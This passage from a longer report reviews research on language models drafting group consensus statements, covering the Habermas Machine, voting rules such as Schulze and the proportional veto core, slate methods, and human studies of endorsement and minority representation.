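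In chat mode, much of the agreement came from the agents' influence on each other. When agents could see one another's messages, 87% of groups ended with identical answers, compared with 31% when they could not. The share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer also rose, from about 5% to 32%. The reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer even without seeing each other's messages. Instructing agents to stay in their assigned roles reduced consensus somewhat, but reminding them of their starting answer at every turn did not reduce it further.

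Shao acknowledges limits to this finding. The decision to focus on the 45 fully active groups came after the results were in, and those groups were smaller than average. The main evidence comes from one puzzle and one DeepSeek model, though a second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did across all 100 groups. A logic puzzle also has a right answer that everyone can converge on, unlike most questions that juries consider.

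A small classroom test found the opposite. Shao used agents to replay discussions among 20 people in five groups about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents changed their starting opinions less than the people had. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern. Still, if the direction of the error depends on the question, organisers can't correct a simulated jury's result by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement. An 80% vote among delegates might correspond to a lower vote among the jurors on one question and a higher one on another.

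## Rules for choosing a statement that is fair to everyone

An aggregation rule turns several people's ratings or rankings into one choice. The Habermas Machine, for example, uses one to pick a winning draft from predicted votes. Sensible rules can pick different drafts from the same ratings, so organisers have to defend whichever rule they use.

### Four rules, three winners

Suppose five jurors rate three drafts on a scale from 1 to 10. Three jurors hold one view of the question, and the other two hold the opposite view.

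| Draft | Rating from each of the three | Rating from each of the two | Total | Product | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **32** | 1,000 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 29 | **5,488** | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 25 | 3,125 | **5** |

Three common rules work directly with the ratings. If uᵢ is juror i's rating of a draft, the rules choose the draft with

- the greatest total satisfaction, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ;
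- the greatest product of satisfactions, u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, which economists call Nash welfare;
- the best outcome for the worst-off person, which is the highest value of min(u₁, …, uₙ).

X has the greatest total, since moving from Y to X gives the majority nine more points and takes six from the minority. Y has the greatest product, because a product responds to proportional changes. Moving from Y to X raises each majority rating by less than half, from 7 to 10, but cuts each minority rating to a quarter, from 4 to 1. The worst-off rule selects Z, which nobody likes much. It would still select Z over Y if the majority had 300 jurors instead of three, although all 300 would drop from 7 to 5 so that two could rise from 4 to 5.

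The fourth rule, the Schulze method, uses only each juror's ranking of the drafts. It selects X because three of the five jurors rank X first.

Bakker and colleagues used a single formula that covers the first three rules:

W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much inequality counts against a draft. At α = 0 the formula gives the average rating, which ranks drafts in the same order as the total. As α approaches 1, the result approaches the nth root of the product of the ratings, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest rating. In the example, X wins when α is below about 0.3, Y wins from there to about 4, and Z wins above that. No value of α is mathematically better than another, so whoever sets it makes a political choice.

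The choice may matter less in practice than in the example. Bakker and colleagues had their system select statements under each of the three rules, and participants then rated the results. No rule was reliably better than the others at achieving its own aim. In the only statistically significant difference, statements chosen for the highest average left the least satisfied person better off than statements chosen for that person's benefit. The researchers suspect that choosing for the average had already raised the lowest ratings, so the rules had similar effects. Prediction errors may also have contributed, because a rule that depends on a single person's rating can select the wrong statement if that one prediction is wrong. And the rules can select different statements only if the drafts differ as much as X and Z do, which 16 versions of a similar compromise may not.

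A rule that adds up ratings also lets a juror gain influence by exaggerating. Multiplying the ratings partly prevents this, because doubling all of one juror's ratings doubles every draft's product and leaves the winner unchanged. But adding a constant to the ratings can change the result. If everyone's ratings in the example were 10 points higher, X's product would be 968,000 and Y's would be 962,948, so X would win. A personalised reward model's scores have no natural zero, so anyone who multiplies them has to choose one first, and that choice could decide the winner.

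### The Schulze vote and near-duplicate drafts

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method to combine its rankings. Markus Schulze devised the method for elections with a single winner. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), the Wikimedia Foundation, the Debian software project and the Pirate Party of Sweden have adopted it for internal votes.

The method starts by comparing every pair of drafts and counting how many people prefer each one. If one draft beats all the others, it wins. Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three of seven people rank the drafts A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three.

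The method breaks the circle by comparing chains of victories between each pair of drafts. A chain's strength is the number of votes in its weakest link. A beats B and B beats C with five votes each, so A's chain to C through B has a strength of five, while C's strongest chain back to A has a strength of four. A's strongest chain to B also has a strength of five, against four for B's chain back through C. A wins because its strongest chain to each rival is stronger than the rival's strongest chain back.

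This method suits language models because they tend to write near-duplicates. Suppose the model had written X three times with trivial changes. If jurors voted only for their favourite, the three majority jurors might each choose a different version, and Z would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, every version of X beats Z by three votes to two, so one of them wins. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) counts the Schulze method among the very few that have both this property and monotonicity, which means that moving a draft up someone's ranking can never make it lose.

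The Schulze method's protection against near-duplicate drafts strictly covers only drafts that every juror ranks next to each other. Sixteen drafts from one model are probably similar but not interchangeable, and one juror may care about a phrase that the others overlook. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point to an election in which almost identical options still affected the Schulze result.

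Their more serious objection is that the method is "inherently majoritarian". In the example, X beats both rivals by three votes to two, however much the other two jurors hate it. The vote itself therefore doesn't protect a minority, and any protection for the two jurors' views must come from the drafts or the critiques.

Even a good critique may not change which statement wins. Suppose the two jurors ask for a condition in X, and the model writes a revised version that they rate 5 and the majority rates 9. All three majority jurors still prefer the original, so it would win the Habermas Machine's final vote by three to two, even though the revision looks like an excellent compromise. The revision wins only if at least one majority juror prefers it. Critiques therefore help most when the minority asks for something the majority has little reason to oppose, such as an exemption for disabled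 drivers in a plan to close a street.

The drafter could also protect the two jurors by never writing X, but then the model would determine how much protection they get, and participants could not check this the way they can check a vote count.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi and colleagues propose building the protection into the rule instead. They use an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, the proportional veto core. A group of people can block a draft if they all prefer enough of the other drafts to it, and a larger group needs fewer alternatives. In the notation of *k-Approval Veto* (2025), a group T of the n voters blocks a draft if everyone in T prefers each draft in some set S, and

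|T|/n > 1 − |S|/m

where m is the number of drafts. The core consists of the drafts that no group can block.

In the five-person example, the two minority jurors prefer both Y and Z to X. They make up 40% of the group, which is more than 1 − 2/3, or about 33%, so they can block X. The three majority jurors prefer both X and Y to Z, so they can block Z in the same way. They can't block Y, because they prefer only X to it. Blocking Y would therefore take more than 67% of the group, and they make up 60%. Y is the only draft that nobody can block.

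The veto gives a dissenter more power when there are more drafts. With 16 drafts, one member of a group of five can rule out their three least favourite, and two members who agree can rule out six. With a shortlist of four, one person can't rule out any. Applying the veto to the predicted votes on all 16 drafts would therefore protect a lone dissenter much better, but the result would depend on how accurate those predictions were.

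Jurors can also find a draft in the core by taking turns eliminating drafts. If five people have six drafts, each person in turn strikes out the remaining draft they like least, and the last one left is always in the core. This method is easy to explain and needs no ratings, but the result can depend on who goes first.

The veto rule still needs varied drafts. If 14 of the 16 drafts are versions of X, the two minority jurors can block only six of them, so a version of X will survive. But the rule works well against rare bad drafts. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it. Under the veto rule, any group larger than 1% of the voters can block it.

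Some rules fall between these two positions. They give a draft more weight the more people rank it among their top k choices, and *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes k as controlling the trade-off between majority power and minority protection. At k = 1, only first choices count, so in the example Y has no weight and X is the only draft that nobody can block. At k = 2 or k = 3, Y is the only draft that nobody can block. An organiser could therefore choose k according to how much they want to favour majorities, and announce it in advance.

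To compare the rules, Chooi and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 people with varied backgrounds, write one statement for each and rank all the statements from each person's point of view. They gave each voting rule only 20 people's rankings of 20 of the statements, then measured how far the winning statement lay outside the core for all 100 people. A score of zero means no group could block the statement, and 0.01 means some group exceeded the requirement for blocking it by one percentage point.

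On abortion, a veto rule averaged 0.0008 and the Schulze method 0.0108. On the other five topics, the Schulze method averaged 0.004 or less. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes did worse than choosing at random on every topic. The veto rule's lead over the Schulze method is not surprising, because the researchers measured success by the standard the veto rule is designed to meet. The Schulze winners were also usually close to the core, perhaps because the simulated people held many different views, so few groups split as cleanly as the three jurors did from the two.

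### A slate instead of a single statement

If a group is deeply divided, any single statement may be one-sided or say almost nothing. A slate, or set of statements, avoids this by giving different parts of the group different statements. This requires a rule for how many statements each part gets.

Suppose a slate of five statements is meant to represent 100 people. Each statement should represent 20 people, so any 20 who agree on something are entitled to one. A slate satisfies *justified representation* if, whenever 20 or more people would all approve of some possible statement, at least one of them approves of a statement on the slate.

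That condition still permits a misleading slate. If 80 people hold one view and 20 the opposite, a slate with one statement for each side and three that nobody supports would pass. Fish and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, *balanced justified representation*. It assigns each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement. The slate fails if, for some rating level θ, 20 or more people all rate their assigned statements below θ but would all rate the same other statement at θ or higher. In the example, the majority must get four statements. With only three, 20 of its members would be assigned to statements they don't support, and the slate would fail. The minority must get the fifth.

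If exactly 20 people agree, the guarantee requires only that one of them have a suitable statement, and the other 19 may have statements they dislike. It protects larger groups better. In a group of 40, at least 21 people must be satisfied, because 20 dissatisfied people could object.

Fish and colleagues build the slate one statement at a time:

1. The language model looks for a statement that 20 of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible.
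2. The program adds it to the slate and assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it.
3. The program sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process until everyone has a statement.

To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5. Until the program assigns the first of them, all 20 are still available, so the best statement it can find must have 20 ratings of 5 or more. The first person it assigns therefore gets a statement they rate at least 5, and the group has no valid complaint. The argument covers every statement the model could write, but it requires perfect predictions and a model that always finds the best statement.

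GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a given set of people but poor at working out which people could agree. So the researchers had it rate each person's agreement with 50 points taken from summaries of the participants' answers, and grouped people with similar ratings. GPT-4o then wrote statements for several of these groups, and the program kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

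The researchers tested the method on abortion, using the written answers of the 100 US residents from their prediction experiment. It produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated these statements and five more that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original answers. For each set of five, the researchers assigned 20 of the new participants to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible.

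| Result among 100 people | Slate built step by step | Slate from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Felt represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Felt represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating of assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group that shared a better statement from the other slate | 5 | 9 |

Both slates did well, and the differences between them are small for a sample of 100 people and one question. The average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, so most of the satisfaction came from matching people to one of several statements, not from texts that appealed to everyone. A violation would take a group of 20, and neither slate came close to one, but the last row compares each slate only with the five statements on the other. Fish and colleagues suggest a further check that a jury could also use. Participants would vote on each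 other's statements as well as the slate, and the group would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation.

A slate reports disagreement well, but it gives the sponsor several positions and no recommendation. It could therefore accompany a jury's adopted text more easily than replace it.

### PROSE and a budget of words

A slate of five statements has its size set in advance, although opinion may not divide into five equal parts. In a 2025 successor, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia replace the fixed number with a word limit. Their program, PROSE, divides the words equally among the participants. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so 20 people can claim a statement of 40 words and five people can claim one of ten. A small group can therefore get a short statement of its own instead of sharing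 one.

The guarantee also holds in a weaker form when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, the guarantee weakens by two levels, so a group has a valid complaint only if its members would rate another statement well above their own. If the model finds statements with only half the support of the best possible ones, a group must be twice as large for the guarantee to cover it. Boehmer and his colleagues prove that no method could do much better with queries this inaccurate.

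The researchers tested PROSE on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table shows the average score, from 1 to 6, for how well people's assigned statements represented them. The figure in brackets is the share of 100 sampled alternative statements that revealed a violation of proportionality.

| Data | PROSE | PROSE with a fixed number of statements | One prompt |
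|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 (19%) | 3.05 (31%) | 2.76 (65%) |
| Birth control, mainly extreme ratings | 3.87 (14%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.10 (36%) |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 (10%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.75 (39%) |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 (5%) | 2.76 (22%) | 3.06 (13%) |

PROSE had the best results on all four, even though the version with a fixed number of statements wrote two to three times as many words. But GPT-4o gave these scores, and none of the people who wrote the reviews or suggestions rated a slate. On the obesity drug, a prompt with no reviews scored 3.15, better than the 2.75 for a prompt with all of them. Either generic statements represented these patients surprisingly well, or the scores are a poor measure of what the patients would have thought.

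The process is also slow. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that this kind of method makes many calls to a language model to find each new statement. PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes per dataset, which would be acceptable overnight between two jury sessions but not during a short break.

### Building fairness into each word choice

The methods so far choose among finished drafts, so they cannot correct a bias that all the drafts share. Blair and Larson apply a fairness rule while the model is still writing. They again use likelihood, estimating how well each possible next fragment suits a person from its probability given that person's opinion.

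Their first method produces a lottery over statements instead of a single statement. They want the lottery to be in the *ex-ante core*, meaning that no group could do better by taking its proportional share of the draw and using it as it liked. Formally, a lottery p is in the core if there is no group S and other lottery p′ for which

(|S|/n) × Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for everyone in S

with a strict inequality for at least one member, where Uᵢ is person i's expected satisfaction.

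With the five jurors' ratings, this rules out always adopting X or always adopting Z. Always adopting X gives the two minority jurors a satisfaction of 1 each. They can object because using their 40% share of the draw for Z would give each of them an expected satisfaction of 0.4 × 5 = 2. The majority can object to always adopting Z because it gives them only 5, while a 60% chance of X would give them 6. Neither side can object to always adopting Y, which gives the majority 7 and the minority 4, because their shares of the draw would give them at most 6 and 2 respectively.

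A lottery that maximises the product of everyone's expected satisfaction is always in the core. In the example, that lottery selects Y every time. With other ratings, it might divide its probability among several drafts. A minority could then have a fair chance of a statement it likes but still end up with one it hates, which would be hard to present as the group's consensus.

Finding the best lottery also requires comparing all the possible texts. A model with only two options at each of 50 steps could produce more than a quadrillion. Blair and Larson demonstrated the method on an artificial problem with three options at each of four steps, which gives 81 texts. For longer texts, they suggest choosing whole blocks at a time. The guarantee then covers only texts made from those blocks, and they prove that excluding a good statement in this way can make the result worse by an arbitrarily large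 factor.

Their second method writes one statement and tries to make it as suitable as possible for the worst-off participant. It uses *beam search*, which develops several partial texts side by side:

1. The program extends each partial text with several likely next fragments.
2. It scores every extended text for each participant and keeps only the lowest of those scores.
3. It retains the four texts whose lowest scores are best, and repeats the process until they are complete.
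4. A language model repairs the ending of the best one if it is repetitive or unfinished.

Blair and Larson compared this with other methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine study. They measured *perplexity*, which is e^−s, where s is the average log probability of a text's fragments. A perplexity of 2 means the model gave the fragments a typical probability of one half. For each statement they reported the highest perplexity across participants, so a lower figure means a better fit for the worst-off participant.

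| Method | Worst-case perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Search that looks four fragments ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

These figures are weak evidence of which statement people would prefer. The comparison used only three questions and no human ratings, and beam search had an advantage because it built its text to optimise the score used to judge the results. Llama 3.1 8B calculated the scores and wrote all the statements except the original Habermas Machine's, which Chinchilla wrote. This put the original Habermas Machine at a further disadvantage, because a model may assign higher probability to text in its own style.

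The score can be misleading, as it was for the question of whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Two participants answered yes, two answered no, and the fifth thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. The beam-search statement from the first run says that we are not, although two of the five had said the opposite. Beam search still averaged 3.22 on this question. The best of four drafts acknowledged both the freedoms that many people enjoy and the need for reform, but that method averaged 8.57, a worse score. The beam-search sentence probably scored better because its wording was conventional.

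Blair and Larson report a fairer test in an appendix, using five questions and statements written by another model, Gemma 2 9B. They calculated perplexity with both Gemma and Llama. They also had GPT-4.1 rank the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant, and recorded each statement's worst rank.

| Method | Perplexity, scored by Gemma | Perplexity, scored by Llama | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 (1 is best) |
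|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of five drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine, five drafts | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

With Llama as an outside scorer, beam search did worse than even the best of five drafts. In GPT-4.1's rankings, beam search's lead over the prompted Habermas Machine almost disappeared. Selecting the best of 50 finished drafts did better than beam search on all three measures. That method is also designed to favor the worst-off participant, so the results somewhat support that goal, but not applying it at every word. Keeping more partial texts didn't reliably help beam search. With eight instead of four, it did worse on all three measures, probably because the program discards texts that begin badly but would have ended well.

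The prompted Habermas Machine did no better with more drafts. Its perplexity, as scored by Gemma, was 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with 50. This would be expected if its vote mainly follows the majority, because having more drafts to choose from may then not help the person who likes the result least.

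## Whether participants accept the model's statements

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine on people in the United Kingdom in 2023, which gives more direct evidence of acceptance than scores calculated by a language model. Such scores can't show whether people would accept what the model writes. The study had 5,734 participants, including 2,473 who supplied training data. The team registered its sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The main measure was endorsement, which participants rated by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?" on a seven-point scale. They rated the quality of the argument separately.

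### Against human mediators

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. The team trained the mediators to write group statements and offered a bonus for winning statements that could raise their base pay by up to about half. On each of four questions, the other members wrote their opinions and then compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

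This is a modest lead, about five wins for every four losses. In their abstract, Tessler and colleagues link the preference for AI statements to 5,734 participants, but only 439 people took part in this comparison, about 75 of them as mediators.

Length may explain part of the lead. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the team had tried several ways to get mediators to write more. Length affected the rankings and both kinds of rating. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the analysis adjusted for length, but the main article makes this claim only for endorsement, so some of the 56% could reflect a preference for longer texts.

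The team also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. That may refer to the finding about the writer's own opinion, but a statement that doesn't reflect its writer's opinion can still omit a participant's view.

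All the mediators were lay people with a little training, so the experiment is weak evidence about professional facilitators. Each mediator also wrote only one statement, while the machine could draft 16 and choose among them by predicted votes. Drafting many statements quickly is part of what the system offers, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes. But the experiment had no critique round, so the mediators could not learn what they had got wrong. And in many citizens' juries, the jurors write the text themselves over several rounds. A jury deciding whether to use the Habermas Machine would want to know how its statements compare with text written that way, but the experiment did not test this.

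More recent evidence on mediation has the same weakness. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) assigned people in a dispute to an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and suggested trade-offs more often. Their advantage in helping people find solutions that benefited both sides was only marginally significant.

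### Revised statements against first drafts

Three further cohorts, totalling 1,692 people in 349 groups, went through the full procedure, including critiques. In the final choice, participants preferred the revised statement to the first 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in the three cohorts, and the preference remained after the team adjusted for length.

People who have criticised a statement might favour the revision just because they want to believe their effort improved it. To test this, the team recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. All of them wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

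This is the study's best evidence for how a jury might use a model, because juries already revise drafts in response to critiques and often have too little time to do it. About a third of choices still favoured the first version. Some of those participants may have seen little difference between the two texts, while others may have lost a sentence they cared about, and the percentages don't show how many were in each group. The study also has no human benchmark for this step, so a mediator given the same critiques might have improved the statement just as much.

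### Whether groups became less divided

Accepting a statement is different from changing one's mind, so the team also measured participants' positions on the underlying question. Before and after the session, they rated a plain claim such as "Taxes are too high". The group-agreement index is the gap between the share who agreed, to any extent, and the share who disagreed:

group agreement = | % agreeing − % disagreeing |

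A group of five scores 20 points if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous. If one of the two dissenters in the three-to-two split moves to neutral, the score rises to 40.

The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so one such switch in every five discussions would produce an average rise of eight. The share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, and the other two cohorts showed similar shifts. This is a loose standard, because a group counts as unanimous whether its members strongly agree or only lean that way.

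Groups converged somewhat more often on the initial majority's view. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Participants' own accounts suggest that some of their acceptance had little to do with changing their minds. They reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of cases and not moving at all in 60%. In 67% of cases, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. The overlap means that in at least a quarter of cases, people whose views had not changed thought the statement expressed those views better than they had. This helps people who find writing hard, but it also means that participants may rate a statement highly partly because it is well worded.

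In another cohort, 372 people in 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Their agreement did not change, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant. The article's summary describes them as having "directly exchanged views", which could mislead, because they could not reply to each other. They also wrote no critiques, so they had less reason to think the question through again. The result therefore shows that the mediated procedure reduced division more than reading and rating opinions did, but not that it would do better than a good conversation.

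The effect may not depend on a language model either. In the experiment with human mediators, the team separately analysed discussions in which the mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, and found similar convergence. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the idea that people move closer when someone gives them a good account of what they share. Tessler and colleagues suggest that private mediation may be the cause, whoever mediates. If so, a jury that dislikes AI drafting could get much of the benefit from a skilled human drafter, though more slowly.

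### A virtual assembly of 200 people

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test a more representative group, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects people by lot for citizens' assemblies. It recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

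Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as earlier cohorts had, and group agreement rose again. Because all the groups had the same questions, the team could also check whether opinion across the assembly moved in one direction. They found some evidence that it did on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
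| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the rise could be due to chance. Views on the other two questions, the retirement age and the value of the internet, showed no clear shift.

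On asylum and national pride, support went from a minority to a majority, so a government that consulted the assembly would have received a different answer afterwards. The cause of the shifts therefore matters a good deal. Chance is unlikely to explain the results in the first two rows, on prisons and asylum. Testing nine questions at the usual 5% threshold gives a 37% probability of at least one false alarm, but these two results would pass a much stricter test. The other three are less secure. The assembly also had no comparison group that answered the same questions twice without deliberating.

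A slant in the model's writing could also be the cause. The team checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check depends on differences between groups, so it could easily miss a slant that affected every group's statements equally.

The event resembled a citizens' assembly more in how it recruited participants than in what they did. Participants heard no witnesses, had no fact-finding stage and covered three questions an hour. Some changed their minds about asylum policy without hearing from anyone who runs, studies or has been through the asylum system. They may have thought more carefully about their new opinions, but they had little new information to base them on.

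The 200 people never agreed on one shared text. The study tested groups of at most five, so there were separate statements for around 40 groups on each question. High endorsement within each group doesn't show that its members would have accepted another group's statement. An actual assembly would have to merge those statements or choose among them, then put the result to everyone.

### Replications, newer models and other countries

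No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the Habermas Machine experiments. Tessler and colleagues see no reason why their findings should be specific to the United Kingdom, but they did not test this. The drafting model dates from 2022. A current model would probably write better statements, but it is not known whether people would endorse them more or converge more after reading them.

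The nearest real use took place in much harder conditions. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. It treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three sides. After separate dialogues for each side, about 120 people joined a common one. They wrote short statements and voted on a sample of one another's, and software estimated the missing votes. The organisers then looked for statements with support on every side, partly by ranking each one by its lowest level of agreement:

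score = min(agreement on side 1, agreement on side 2, agreement on side 3)

Each statement's score was its lowest level of agreement on any side, so a statement with 95%, 90% and 60% agreement would score 60% and rank below one with 70% on each side. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed the best statements into a shorter list, with instructions to keep the participants' own words. Language experts and representatives of all sides reviewed the list, and everyone voted on the result.

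The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement on every side. Participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. The dialogue also produced five messages to residents of the region, each with at least 84% agreement on every side.

These figures are impressive for a group that began with little hope of a useful joint dialogue. They are weaker evidence about the model, because Konya and colleagues had no comparison group and all the participants were already working for peace. The model also had an easier task than the Habermas Machine, which looks for a compromise among conflicting paragraphs. It only reworded statements that already seemed to have support on all sides. That easier task may be a good reason for a jury to copy the method.

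Newer models have also facilitated live conversations. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with either of two styles of AI facilitation. Participants also felt about equally heard, averaging 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either style. Another part of the study compared three models. Participants rated one well below the other two for productivity, at 3.1 against 4.1 and 4.2, but satisfaction was between 4.3 and 4.4 for all three, so people can evidently be content with a discussion without thinking that the AI helped.

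Much of the closest follow-up work is not independent of the original study. Michiel Bakker, joint lead author of the Habermas Machine study, also co-authored the peacebuilding study, *Habermolt*, and an experiment with American students on wording policies to win support. Simulated participants can't replace real ones, since Shao found that groups of AI agents reached full agreement far more often than the people they simulated. A convincing replication would need another team, a current model and real participants, preferably with professional facilitators for comparison.

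### What endorsement can show

Endorsement is worth measuring because if most members of a group read a statement and say they personally agree with it, the drafter has at least avoided attributing to them views they reject. However, each person rates the statement as they understand it, and people may understand it differently.

One such case arose in the peacebuilding process. In their separate dialogue, Israeli Jewish participants supported a statement that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 crossed a red line. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the results, some worried that this would also rule out explaining why the attack had happened. The group agreed that claiming the attack was morally right remained unacceptable, but that analysing its causes was acceptable. The votes had not revealed this ambiguity, which emerged because people discussed what the statement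 would forbid.

Vagueness can also win support directly. In the earlier example about smoking at home, all four people could have endorsed a statement that smoking is harmful, although it did not say whether to ban it. By contrast, the MIT student assembly's text on fossil fuel divestment lost its majority when the students added a deadline. *Habermolt* explains that a text setting out who must do what, and by when, gives some participants a reason to reject it. The two model judges rated how much a policymaker could act on each text. They gave the platform's winning statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for summaries from a prompt that asked for specifics.

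Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, watched people learn to exploit this. They asked 44 university students in the United States to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. After each draft, GPT-4.1 predicted how much each of 90 previously interviewed people would support it, and the students whose policies won the most support could earn a $50 bonus. The students thus did the writing that a drafting system maximising predicted approval would do itself. Some students could also listen to recordings of the interviewees' reasons, while the others saw only how support was distributed.

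The researchers scored the quality of each policy as

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

V is 1 for a serious attempt and 0 otherwise. S measures how specific the policy is, from 0 to 3, and J measures how well the text justifies it, from 0 to 2. P is 1 if the text acknowledges an opposing view. A serious statement that gives only a general direction, without reasons or any mention of the other side, scores 0.11.

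Both groups of students raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. But those who had heard the recorded reasons averaged 0.46 for quality and the others 0.35, a difference just short of statistical significance. The clearest gap was in acknowledging opposing views, where they averaged 0.59 and 0.31. One student without access to the recordings described adding more and more words to "mask the meaning of the statement itself". The experiment was small, and the interviewees did not vote. GPT-4.1 predicted their support, and real voters might have been harder to mislead. The experiment does show that a drafter who sees only approval figures has little reason to address objections.

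There is no sign that the Habermas Machine beat the human mediators by being vaguer. Outside raters found its statements more informative than the mediators', and the mediators also had a financial incentive to please everyone. But the raters compared only first drafts from small groups, and they judged the machine's statements only relative to the mediators', so both could have been vaguer than a policymaker would like.

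Participants' beliefs about who wrote a statement may also affect their ratings. In the letter summarised by MINT, Cohen and Kugelberg argue that participants may have seen the AI as objective and judged its statements accordingly. An experiment could test this by showing people the same text and telling them, at random, that a person or a program wrote it.

Other critics object to what endorsement leaves out. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that deliberation should also produce mutual respect and acknowledgement, which require people to deal with each other directly. A group might endorse every sentence of a statement without understanding its opponents any better. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) adds that participants should be able to trace how a system has represented their contributions, and to contest it. Endorsement can still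 be a useful measure, but a jury that reported only its approval ratings would not address either objection.

Organisers could ask jurors more precise questions than whether they agree with a statement. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, people rated separately how well a summary represented their opinion and whether they approved of it as a basis for policy. Language models given the same task were poor substitutes, because their ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4 and so accounted for at most 16% of the variation. Jurors therefore have to do the rating themselves. Before the final vote, each juror could also write down one thing that the statement would require the sponsor to do. If 20 jurors endorse a text but give five incompatible answers, they have not yet agreed on a recommendation.

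## Whether minority opinions are represented in the model's text

People sometimes endorse a statement that leaves out what they wrote, so endorsement ratings are not enough to establish whether a model's text represents everyone. To test this more directly, researchers have withheld opinions from the model, calculated which way its statements lean, and scored summaries against one person's opinion at a time. The results are hard to combine, partly because researchers define "minority" differently. Some use it for the smaller side on a yes-or-no question, and others for people with unusual reasons, who may well be on the larger side.

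### Withholding an opinion

When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some people's opinions, those people agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less on average. This average does not separate dissenters from members of the majority.

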